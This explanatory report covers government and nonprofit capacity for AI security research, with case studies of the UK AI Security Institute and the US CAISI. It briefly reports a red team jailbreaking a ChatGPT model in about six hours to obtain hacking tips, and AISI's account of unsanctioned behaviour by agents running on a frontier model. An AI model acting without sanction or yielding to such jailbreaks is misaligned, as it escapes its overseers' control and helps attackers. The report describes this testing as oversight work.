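# Building government and nonprofit capacity for AI security and governance research

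## What research capacity is and why governments and nonprofits lack it

Research capacity is the people, money, computing power, access to AI models and standing that let an institution independently answer technical questions about AI. A health ministry official might need to know whether a newly released model can break into a hospital network. The company that built the model may have an answer, but it also has a commercial interest in the model. To get its own answer, the ministry needs someone to run an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Few governments, and even fewer nonprofits, can run evaluations of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

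Answering the hospital question takes roughly the following:

- People who understand both machine learning and practical hacking. They have to build a realistic copy of a hospital network, and they have to tell a model that can't do the job from a test with a fault in it.
- Computing power. A model that gets more attempts and more time usually finds more, so an evaluator with a small budget tends to underrate it.
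- Access to the model, ideally before release and with the safeguards off. Otherwise the test may only measure how often the model refuses.
- Secure facilities, since a successful test leaves behind a working attack on hospital software.
- Someone obliged to listen, such as a regulator or a hospital authority with a duty to act on the result.

The answer also goes out of date quickly. National AI safety institutes estimated in early 2026 that the length of cyber task a frontier model can finish unaided was doubling every 4.7 months. An estimate from late 2025 had put the doubling time at eight months. Both figures appear in the Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026), a white paper on who pays for independent work on AI and hacking.

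Two kinds of research feed into such answers. AI security research deals with the technology: tests of dangerous capabilities, attacks on models, safeguards against those attacks. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate topics from a list of 105 by importance and by how far $10 million would move them in two years. Six of the ten most promising concerned better evaluations of dangerous capabilities. (Most of the top scores rest on three or four raters each, so the exact order means little. The lean towards testing is more believable.)

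Governance research deals with the rules, institutions and incentives that determine who must test, what they must disclose and who checks. It also needs people with technical skills. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) lists policy tasks that require them, including tracking what AI systems can do, turning a phrase like "high-risk" into criteria, auditing developers and advising courts. The paper cites the Boeing 737 groundings as a warning. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully understand a piece of flight software, which was classified as low-risk and escaped closer scrutiny.

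Using AI in public services is different from doing AI security or governance research. A tax office that installs a chatbot needs engineers and procurement staff, but it could hire hundreds of them without making the government any more able to test a frontier model.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) compares 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation, but weaker in technical evaluation and in verification and compliance. The comparison doesn't cover classified work, so it probably understates what a few security agencies can do.

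### The 1% figure

The most quoted figure about the shortage is that under 1% of new AI PhDs go to work for the US government. That was about right for 2021 but is now out of date.

The data come from the Computing Research Association's annual survey of PhD-granting computing departments in the United States and Canada, most recently published as the *Taulbee Survey 2025*. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, put the government share for 2021 at 0.67%. Subtracting the other sectors from the total in the report's chart leaves two people in government. Reuel and colleagues repeated the claim in June 2024, citing a 2017 publication, but their accompanying figures (over 65% to the private sector, more than 25% to academia) fit the 2021 data.

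The figure covers less than people usually assume:

- It combines the United States and Canada, so it isn't a figure for the US government.
- It counts first jobs only and misses anyone who joins government after ten years in industry.
- It includes only people who specialised in AI within computer science, computer engineering or information departments. Physicists, statisticians and people with a master's degree don't appear, and some of them make perfectly good evaluators.
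- It depends on departments replying. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* gives response rates of 61 to 83% since 2004, and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) puts the average for US institutions at 73%.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the government share for 2024 higher, at 1.96%, which works out to nine people. The share has nearly tripled, but the numbers remain small. The same chart implies eight people in 2014, at most nine in any year since 2010, and 77 in all over fifteen years. Over that period, the number going into industry rose from 76 a year to 288. Government has therefore taken only a handful of new AI PhDs each year since 2010, while the field around it has grown.

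### Why governments struggle to hire

Pay is the obvious cause, since no civil service comes near what hedge funds and AI companies offer new PhDs. According to Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), a hedge fund may pay a quantitative researcher fresh out of a PhD more than $1 million a year in total compensation, and AI companies now compete for the same people. These candidates have often spent up to seven years on stipends of about $40,000.

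Pay doesn't explain everything, though. Universities can't match company salaries either, yet the industry share of new AI PhDs fell from a peak of 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024, and the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145, according to a Stanford HAI report. When CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, surveyed AI PhDs from US universities about future jobs, 31% said they would consider government, against 68% for a large company. Respondents valued growth opportunities, professional culture, technical challenges and ownership of their research. Saying you would consider a job is not a commitment, but 31% is about fifteen times the share who go into government, so some of those with a mild interest must be lost before they start work there.

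Slow hiring is one reason governments lack research capacity. A company can decide on a candidate in a few weeks, but a government normally has to advertise the post publicly, score applicants against set criteria and then vet the chosen candidate. Good candidates take other offers in the meantime. The delay matters more in this field than in most because AI capabilities change so quickly. If a post takes five months to fill, the length of cyber task a model can complete will have doubled in that time, at the rate of early 2026.

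Fixed job grades limit what governments can offer researchers. Most US federal professionals are paid on the General Schedule, which has fifteen grades, and a new PhD usually starts around grade 11 or 12. A 27-year-old who is among the best in the world at attacking language models has little seniority and manages nobody, so no grade is an obvious fit, and a manager who wants to pay that person more needs an exemption. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI; the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) got an exemption in the form of its own technical pay scale.

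Nationality and clearance rules also shrink the pool of candidates. Most US federal civil service posts require citizenship, and security clearances almost always do. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), non-citizens make up nearly half of the people who earn AI-relevant PhDs at US institutions. Stanford HAI, using a different classification, put nonresidents at 55% of PhD graduates in AI software fields in 2024. On either measure, the citizenship requirement excludes about half of the newest specialists from most federal posts. The next cohorts will look similar. US and Canadian computing departments received 29,071 international applications for doctoral places in 2025 and 6,419 domestic ones, according to the Computing Research Association. Britain is somewhat more open because many civil service posts accept Irish and Commonwealth citizens, but higher levels of vetting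 usually require years of residence.

Conflict-of-interest rules are most restrictive for the people with the most relevant experience. US law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company in which they hold a financial stake. Researchers who leave an AI company often own shares in it, which can be hard to sell if the company is unlisted. Unless they sell the shares or get a waiver, they can't work on the models they know best. The rule protects the credibility of a public body's findings, because a tester who profits from a good result isn't independent.

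It's hard to say how many AI researchers each of these rules excludes, because a candidate has to satisfy all of them. Someone who would accept the pay cut may not meet the citizenship requirement, and someone who does meet it may drop out before the vetting ends. Reforming only one rule may therefore change little.

### Computing power and model access

A body that manages to hire researchers still needs access to models and computing power. The Paris Peace Forum cites a count in which industry produced 87 of the notable AI models of 2025 and academia produced one. Public computing power for research is growing, but it remains a fraction of what companies own, and little of it suits tests under realistic conditions. Measured capability keeps rising with the computing power an evaluator uses, so an evaluator who runs out early will underestimate what the model can do. In the hospital case,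 the evaluator would tell the ministry that the network is safer than it is.

Access to models depends mostly on developers' consent. It has improved for a small number of national bodies and approved evaluators, and some jurisdictions are starting to make it compulsory, though on terms that favour regulators and the evaluators they designate. Everyone else relies on access that a developer can withdraw. In its July 2026 action plan on cybersecurity and AI, the European Commission promised contingency measures in case a provider restricts or cuts off a model. The Commission also observed that most external evaluation of advanced models takes place outside the EU.

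*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours, which legally protect outsiders who test models. These would help a university group that fears a lawsuit, but they would not by themselves oblige a company to provide a model before release or with its safeguards off. The hospital question requires both kinds of access.

Research capacity also requires someone who is obliged to listen to the findings, and this can be missing even where the testing is good. A US executive order of June 2026 gave the National Security Agency a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of frontier models. The findings are shared only as appropriate, so a health official may never see them.

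### What holds nonprofits back

Nonprofits aren't bound by civil service rules, so they can hire foreigners, set their own salaries and make an offer in a week. Their first difficulty is getting funding, which only a few people give out.

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, which had granted about $330 million to the field by 2023. There are only a few others, mostly American and British. The risk of relying on so few funders became clear in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its research fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months. Its grantees suddenly lost their support, and no other funder was ready to take them on. Governments have not filled the gap either. Britain and Canada fund some outside research, but the German, Japanese and US evaluation bodies test models without funding any, according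 to the Paris Peace Forum.

The Forum also estimates that about one dollar of philanthropic money goes to AI safety and security for every four hundred invested in AI capabilities. The figures in its reference list, hundreds of billions of dollars a year for capabilities and about $200 million for safety and security, imply a ratio closer to a thousand to one. Neither ratio counts what companies and governments themselves spend on safety. The white paper is based on a consultation with researchers and funders in ten countries, and it ends by inviting funders to join the Forum's own programme, so much of its evidence of unmet need comes from people who stand to gain from efforts to meet it. Even with these limitations, AI capabilities almost certainly receive more money than safety and security.

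Grants are also slow to arrive and often too short for the work. A representative of a US philanthropy told the Forum that payment comes about five months after the call for proposals at best, and that board approval and payments abroad can both cause delays. A grant of a year or two can pay for a test but seldom for a team. O'Brien and colleagues found eight topics that their specialists rated highly important but out of reach for $10 million over two years, including protection of the keys that guard model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and methods for working out what a model has learned. The researchers infer that these topics need larger programmes over several years. A nonprofit that depends on successive short grants can't sensibly start such a programme.

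Senior mentors are scarce largely because the field is young. AI safety research was a niche with a few specialised donors until Britain set up the first national institute in late 2023, so few people have ten years' experience in it, and those who do are in demand everywhere. A new graduate can learn to run an existing evaluation fairly quickly. Learning to judge which evaluation is worth running, or when a striking result is an artefact, takes longer and usually requires guidance from someone experienced. Taking on more juniors therefore won't increase the number of experienced people for at least several years.

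AI companies hire people whom nonprofits have trained. They offer higher pay and, often more persuasively, better computing power and access to models that outsiders can't use. Career incentives outside the companies make leaving easier, because funding and publication still favour people who stay within one discipline, while the people most in demand combine machine learning with operational security.

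### Whether talent is the real limit

Some people doubt that talent is the problem at all. AISI hired able technical staff, and so did the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI; originally the US AI Safety Institute, and CAISSI since autumn 2026). On a small budget, CAISI has assessed dozens of frontier models, some of them in classified settings. These sceptics conclude that the main limits are money, authority and access, which another training programme would not fix.

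If able people were the binding limit, a public body with good access and a clear job would still have empty posts or produce weak work. The British and American record counts against that, since the rest of the field now relies on national institutes for its estimates of cyber progress. If institutions were the limit, skilled people outside them would lack equipment and access rather than ideas. One independent researcher in Switzerland told the Paris Peace Forum that the field broadly knows what to study but lacks the shared infrastructure to study it well. The 31% who would consider a government job are also consistent with institutions being the limit.

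But the record comes from two rich countries with strong universities and AI companies close by. It shows that there are enough good people to staff two institutes, but not that there are enough for two dozen governments and the nonprofits as well. When a researcher moves from a nonprofit to AISI, the total number of researchers stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues cite shortages of both skilled researchers and money, though as a premise of their survey rather than a finding. The Forum's respondents consider the mix of machine learning and security skills the hardest thing to build and keep.

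The objection is probably right about most candidates, since able people will work for a government that gives them models, computers and something useful to do. It is probably wrong about hybrid specialists and people who can lead a team, who are in short supply. Good recruitment by two institutes doesn't increase their number. If no institution is ready to hire newly trained people, they may go to the AI companies, and without new training, an institute has to hire its staff away from other organizations.

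*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the public capacity needed. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify AI developers who opt in, and certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that because only a few firms build frontier systems, government can keep track of them without a massive near-term expansion of the state. Government would need fewer experts, but it would still need some to judge the certifiers and to test the security of models before release, which Ball lists as a desirable safeguard. Private evaluators would draw on the same small pool of experts, and Reuel and colleagues point out that third-party auditors also have capacity shortages.

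### The routes tried so far

Governments, nonprofits and companies have tried six main ways to close the gap. Each goes at some of the causes and leaves others alone.

- Direct hiring puts researchers on the staff of a public body, as at AISI, CAISI and the EU AI Office. It builds lasting expertise, and it runs into every civil service rule described above.
- Tours of duty are fixed terms in government, usually of one or two years, for people who expect to leave. US Tech Force works this way, as do the fellowships at Britain's science and technology department. A short term makes the pay cut easier to bear, and the knowledge leaves with the person.
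- Outside-paid placements put an expert in an agency, a congressional office or a think tank while a nonprofit covers the salary. The Horizon Fellowship and TechCongress are the main examples. The host gets help it could not afford, from someone whose pay comes from elsewhere.
- Research training gives newcomers a mentor, a stipend and a project. GovAI and RAND do this for governance, and MATS and several AI companies do it mostly for technical work. It enlarges the pool without settling who employs the people in it.
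- Training of serving officials starts from people who already have the clearance, the grade and the ear of a minister, and adds technical knowledge. A few weeks of teaching won't turn them into evaluators, but they may learn what to ask one.
- New organisations are the aim of residencies that support founders for some months, on the theory that certain work has no existing institution willing to house it. They need senior people from the start, and they compete for the same few funders as everyone else.

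## The UK AI Security Institute: recruiting researchers into the civil service

AISI is the best-funded attempt by any government to hire its own AI researchers. More than 100 technical staff there test frontier models, often before release, and brief ministers on their findings. To recruit them, the institute needed and got relief from several civil service rules that keep researchers out, including those on open competition, nationality and pay. Its most visible problem in 2026 concerned access to models.

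### From taskforce to institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development surprised even them, in *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express. That summer his government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, under Ian Hogarth, a technology investor. Within eleven weeks it had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge and an advisory board that included the machine learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

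On 2 November 2023, at the end of a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute. The government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave it the job of testing new models before and after release. The dated posts of the AI Security Institute show how it grew from there: 23 new researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, and a technical team of more than 30 by May 2024. The AI Security Institute's *About* page now puts the technical staff at over 100. (The New York Times counted roughly 100 employees of all kinds in the first half of 2026, so the exact size is uncertain.)

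In February 2025, the AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute and gained a team on criminal misuse. Hogarth said that security had been the focus from the start. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which works to make data and AI serve society, was disappointed, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had housed AISI since its launch. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government.

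Hogarth has chaired the body since 2023, but most of the other senior people have changed. The founding director, Ollie Ilott, left in 2025 to run AI policy at DSIT, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him as interim director. In August 2026 Beaumont returned to GCHQ, Henry de Zoete became director and Nate Burnikell became chief strategy officer, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). De Zoete had led the work to set up the institute while he was the prime minister's AI adviser, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*, and Burnikell had been head of safety in the original taskforce.

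### The recruitment exception

A British civil service post normally goes to the best candidate in a fair and open competition. The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, enforces this. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that the rule didn't suit the people it wanted, who were among the most heavily recruited in their fields and were used to going from application to first day in about a week. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what happened next:

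1. DSIT made a business case. It argued that the team had to start work quickly on an urgent goal, and that nobody elsewhere in government had the technical skills.
2. The Commission used a power in section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act, which lets it exempt appointments from open competition when the needs of the civil service justify it. Such exceptions let a department bring in specialists for a fixed period.
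3. It then piloted "Class Approvals". Under these, AISI could appoint a small number of people as long as the type of role and the way of recruiting stayed within agreed limits.
4. AISI reported back regularly. As the Commission gained confidence in the process, it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could use.
5. The Commission has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

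The exception relaxed the rule on open competition, but AISI still had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews, and the Commission still monitored whether AISI kept to the limits. The Commission publishes every exception it approves at Pay Band 2 (roughly director level) and above. Most researchers are well below that level, so the public probably can't check the exceptions for most technical hires.

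It isn't clear how fast hiring became. The one-week figure is the norm in the AI industry, and the Commission gives no equivalent for AISI. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, applicants for technical posts now submit a CV and short statement, take one or two skills assessments such as a coding test, and have two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership. Security checks follow. A team working quickly could perhaps finish the interviews in a week, but is unlikely to finish the checks as well. AISI most likely saves time at the start, because it can approach someone directly instead of advertising and waiting for applications.

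The Commission's account is limited evidence. The regulator wrote it to show that it can be flexible, and quotes only its own chief executive and Jade Leung, then AISI's technology chief. The account doesn't include the number of people hired through the exception or compare them with those hired through open competition. The taskforce's first recruits arrived in 2023, before the pilot existed, so the exception explains only part of AISI's growth. Still, the Commission expanded the arrangement after watching it work and then extended it to others, which it is unlikely to have done if AISI had shown favouritism in hiring.

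### Nationality and vetting

For technical posts, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, who leads the red team (the group that attacks models to find weaknesses), is a 25-year-old American who came after studying at Harvard. A US agency would struggle to hire a British researcher in the same way. Non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for instance through Commonwealth citizenship, settled status or indefinite leave to remain.

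Security vetting partly restores the restriction on hiring that the nationality rule removes. Everyone needs a criminal record check and a baseline security check before starting. Of the three higher levels of vetting, the Counter Terrorism Check and Security Clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting usually requires ten or more. Some AISI posts need none of the three, but the institute says in its advertisements that it strongly prefers people who are eligible for the Counter Terrorism Check. Researchers who have just moved to Britain usually aren't eligible. AISI can still hire them, but it may have to keep them away from the most sensitive work for their first two years, and some will leave before then.

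### What a researcher earns

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has a technical pay scale separate from the framework for other digital jobs in government. Its *Expression of Interest*, an undated advertisement for researchers who study the control of AI agents, splits each salary into an ordinary civil service base and a "technical allowance". The pension column below applies AISI's contribution rate to the base.

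| Level | Total salary | Base | Technical allowance | Employer pension contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | about £11,500 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | about £13,700 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | about £17,900 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | about £21,600 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | about £21,600 |

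The allowance makes up nearly half of the £145,000 Level 7 salary. It is paid as ordinary income but doesn't count toward the pension. The government contributes 28.97% of the £74,605 base, or about £21,600, compared with about £42,000 if it contributed on the full salary. The pension, one of the better reasons to work for the British state, is therefore worth only about 15% of a Level 7 salary, and promotion from Level 6 to Level 7 doesn't increase it.

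AISI pays staff up to £145,000 (about $195,000), except for senior leaders. The New York Times found that many staff had turned down packages worth millions of dollars and some called their time at AISI a "tour of duty".

The institute could afford to pay more. Salary and pension for 100 people at Level 7 would cost about £17 million a year, a quarter of its annual budget. Pay presumably stays down because it would be hard to defend giving a 27-year-old several times the salary of a senior civil servant, who may earn less than £145,000.

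### The budget

AISI has about £66 million per financial year. *AI oversight*, a Bloomberg Opinion piece in Mint, reports that the government gave it £240 million in 2025, which would last a little over three and a half years at that rate. CAISI, its smaller US counterpart, gets about $10 million a year. AISI also has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities, which it shares with other researchers.

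In October 2026 the government promised AISI an additional £120 million as part of its Budget. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) doesn't give a period for this money, though it does for some other sums in the same package, such as £23 million over three years for an institute that studies the economics of AI. The £120 million would raise AISI's annual budget by about 60%, to £106 million, if spread over three years, and would nearly triple it if spent in one. Until the government publishes a yearly figure, it is safest to describe the money as nearly two more years' worth of AISI's present budget, rather than as an annual increase.

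### How findings reach ministers

For about a year, AISI's most direct link to the prime minister was Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. In August 2025 the government announced in *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser* (2025) that she would split her time between Downing Street and AISI. Few scientists in any government have had such access, but it depended on one person's circumstances. Leung gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons at the end of September 2026. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser when the Cabinet Office announced the change in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

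The connection has survived in other forms, as people who built AISI now hold several of the posts that receive its advice. Leung is now AISI's vice-chair and also advises the AI Taskforce, a new unit in the prime minister's office that sets AI strategy for the whole government and is distinct from the 2023 body of the same name. Ilott, AISI's founding director, runs the new unit, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

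Findings about hacking are shared differently, alongside the work of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises organisations on defending themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a model called Mythos because of its skill at finding security flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it, and published its results six days after the announcement. It found Mythos far better at attacking computer systems than any model it had tested before. The government then wrote an open letter to business leaders, and the head of the NCSC made a parallel appeal in the Financial Times. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* lists steps the government already recommended against ordinary attacks, which were making cyber security a matter for the board, getting the basic certification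 and signing up for early warnings. AISI's result made the same advice more urgent and brought it to the attention of company boards.

AISI also influences developers, which may matter as much as its influence on ministers. Davies's team broke through the safeguards of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours, got hacking tips from it, and told OpenAI how they had done it. Davies told the New York Times that companies usually try to fix such faults and report back. AISI has published the results of some pre-release tests itself, including joint tests with its American counterpart of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. Developers summarise others in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. System cards are public and appear quickly, but the developer writes them and decides how much space the outside tester gets.

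AISI's advice most clearly reached a head of government on 30 November 2026, when the institute published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the letter warned that AI capabilities could, on the current course, advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though its signatories said they were highly uncertain. Burnham read that conclusion out to a parliamentary committee. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and promised to seek an international agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* adds that AISI will publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting.

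It is hard to say how much of this was AISI's doing. Burnham might have acted anyway, since he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and a cyberattack, possibly aided by AI, had just knocked out services at the work and pensions ministry. But he had a British assessment to quote, from officials with no product to sell, while most heads of government would have had to rely on the companies.

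### The Alignment Project

In 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, an international coalition that funds outside researchers to do alignment research, which studies how reliably AI systems behave as intended and how to make them more reliable. This research draws on fields as far apart as theoretical computer science and cognitive science, and an institute with 100 technical staff can't employ specialists in all of them.

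The project offers grants of up to £1 million and computing access worth up to £5 million, according to Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025). A board of outside experts, including Bengio and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, guides it. By 19 February 2026 the first cohort had 60 projects, and new partners had brought total funding to £27 million. If all of that went to the first cohort, the average would be £450,000 a project, about what AISI would spend on salary and pension for one Level 7 researcher over two years and eight months.

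Buying research this way avoids nearly every hiring problem described so far. A mathematician in Boston can work on alignment without moving to London, passing British vetting or taking a pay cut. The grants may also enlarge the pool of experts, since they pay people from neighbouring fields to start working on alignment. But AISI gives up control over the work. It can't tell a grantee to drop a proof and test a model that is about to be released, and a grant doesn't by itself give access to unreleased models or classified findings. The project therefore suits slow, basic questions and is a poor substitute for staff on urgent ones. The first grants are less than a year old, so it's too early to judge the research.

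### Voluntary access

AISI relies on companies' consent to test their models, and in September 2026 some stopped giving it. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected partners on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Three weeks later Anthropic and OpenAI launched several more models, and Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from AISI until US authorities had finished their own review. A senior US official defended the request, saying that the companies were American and that every new frontier model got the same treatment (Kelly 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

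The government first replied that AISI was still testing important models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before Mythos 5.1 came out. That was true, but AISI had not tested Mythos 5.1 by mid-September, so it could not have used test results to tell a minister whether the model could break into a British hospital network.

Ministers then negotiated, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit, presents this as a reversal by Washington. Narayan didn't claim that the change was permanent. *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying that a country which depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed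 about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI's access thus depends on both the companies and the US government, and its money and staff gave it no power over either. Its reputation probably helped, since American companies had found its tests useful and Britain could offer Washington something in return. A country without such an institute would have had less to bargain with.

### No regulatory power

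AISI can't order a company to hand over a model, fix a fault or delay a release. The Bloomberg columnist questions the point of monitoring a dangerous technology without being able to stop it, and wants the government to give the institute real authority. She says many of its staff privately favour more government intervention too.

Parliament could deal with reluctant companies by requiring any company that sells a frontier model in Britain to submit it for testing first. Such a law would help much less where the US government forbids the company to comply, or where the developer restricts a model to chosen partners, as with Mythos 5.1, and can leave British customers out.

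There is also a case for leaving AISI as it is. Companies may show more to a tester who can't fine them, and AISI says that its collaborations give it privileged access to how they develop models. But the New York Times reports that its researchers don't learn how the top models are trained. Both could be true if companies explain only their safeguards. In that case, the institute has given up the power to compel companies and got only moderate openness in exchange. The argument for a purely voluntary role was stronger before September 2026, when it became clear that a third party could stop companies from being open with the institute.

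### Turnover

AISI publishes no turnover rate, so the evidence comes from senior departures. Between August and the end of September 2026, it lost its interim director, Beaumont, and its full-time technology chief, Leung. Its careers page also describes Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director. The causes seem to vary. Beaumont's appointment was always interim, and Leung left the full-time post for personal reasons but kept a part-time role.

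Reorganisation is another risk. When Burnham broke up DSIT, Hogarth, who chairs AISI, publicly warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. The change did, however, bring AISI closer to the prime minister.

Some turnover is part of the design. People who take a large pay cut to serve for a limited time expect to leave, and the recruitment exceptions run for a fixed period. The technical team has also more than tripled since May 2024 despite the departures. Several of the most important people who left the institute stayed in government, and its two current leaders have been there since the beginning. Losing ordinary researchers could do more harm, because they know how the tests work and why last year's version failed. The institute has not published a turnover rate, so outsiders can't tell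 how many of them are leaving.

### Closeness to the companies

Many of the people who test models at AISI used to work for the companies that make them. AISI has recruited from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she joined. AISI also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind. The institute has a reason not to offend these companies because it needs their consent, and so do staff who expect to return to industry.

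AISI seems fairly independent of AI companies financially. Taxpayers fund it, and it sells nothing. Hogarth was an early investor in Anthropic but sold his stake after joining AISI, when he still had a mortgage. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, as of 2026, could soon be worth $900 billion, so selling may have cost him a fortune.

The institute also seems willing to publish criticism of AI companies' models. It says it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and in the summer of 2026 it published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5. Anthropic withheld the next version from AISI soon afterwards, which could look like retaliation, but it told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access, which suggests a general restriction. It is harder to check what AISI leaves out, because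 it shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, and its staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements. Some of that secrecy is unavoidable, since instructions for making a weapon such as anthrax should not be published, but it also means that outsiders have to take the institute's independence partly on trust.

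## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: a small expert body with little money or authority

CAISI does much the same work as AISI on about a sixth of the budget. It tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them, assesses foreign models, and is responsible for coordinating other federal agencies on AI risks. No company or agency has to act on CAISI's findings. In 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments. That December, several bills to strengthen or bypass it were still pending in Congress.

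### Origin and names

The Biden administration created the body in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement and writes mostly voluntary technical standards. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials said dropping the word "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in autumn 2026, after President Trump had started calling AI "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* dates his use of the new term to September.

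The center's work changed less than its name. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California and CAISI's main advocate in the House, said at a hearing in January 2026 that the old and new bodies had "many of the same functions". In 2025, for example, CAISI published a comparison of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI with leading American models. At the January hearing, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said CAISI should concentrate on standards because NIST is good at them, but by July he was talking about testing.

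Congress has never passed a law establishing CAISI. Any administration can therefore rename it, redirect it or close it.

### Money and staff

For fiscal 2026 Congress gave CAISI $10 million, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The explanatory statement for the spending bill, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, makes that $10 million a maximum, while it sets a minimum of $55 million for NIST's AI research as a whole. CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund that mostly pays for better government computer systems. The loan is spread over two years and brings CAISI's money for 2026 to about $15 million, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

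Published comparisons of CAISI's funding with AISI's differ mainly because of this loan. Transformer includes it and finds that AISI has almost six times as much money. The Associated Press, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, leaves it out and puts CAISI's funding at one-eighth of AISI's. AISI's £66 million is about $89 million, which is 5.9 times CAISI's $15 million with the loan and 8.9 times its $10 million without it, so the Associated Press probably also used a slightly lower figure for AISI. The comparison without the loan is a better guide to long-term funding, because the loan covers only two years and CAISI presumably has to repay it.

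AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff, according to Transformer. That suggests CAISI has about 30 people, or somewhat more if AISI has many non-technical employees besides its roughly 100 technical ones. That number may have fallen since the summer, because the Associated Press reports departures. AISI has six times the money, so it can spend up to twice as much per employee, though some of the difference probably goes to computing power and outside grants.

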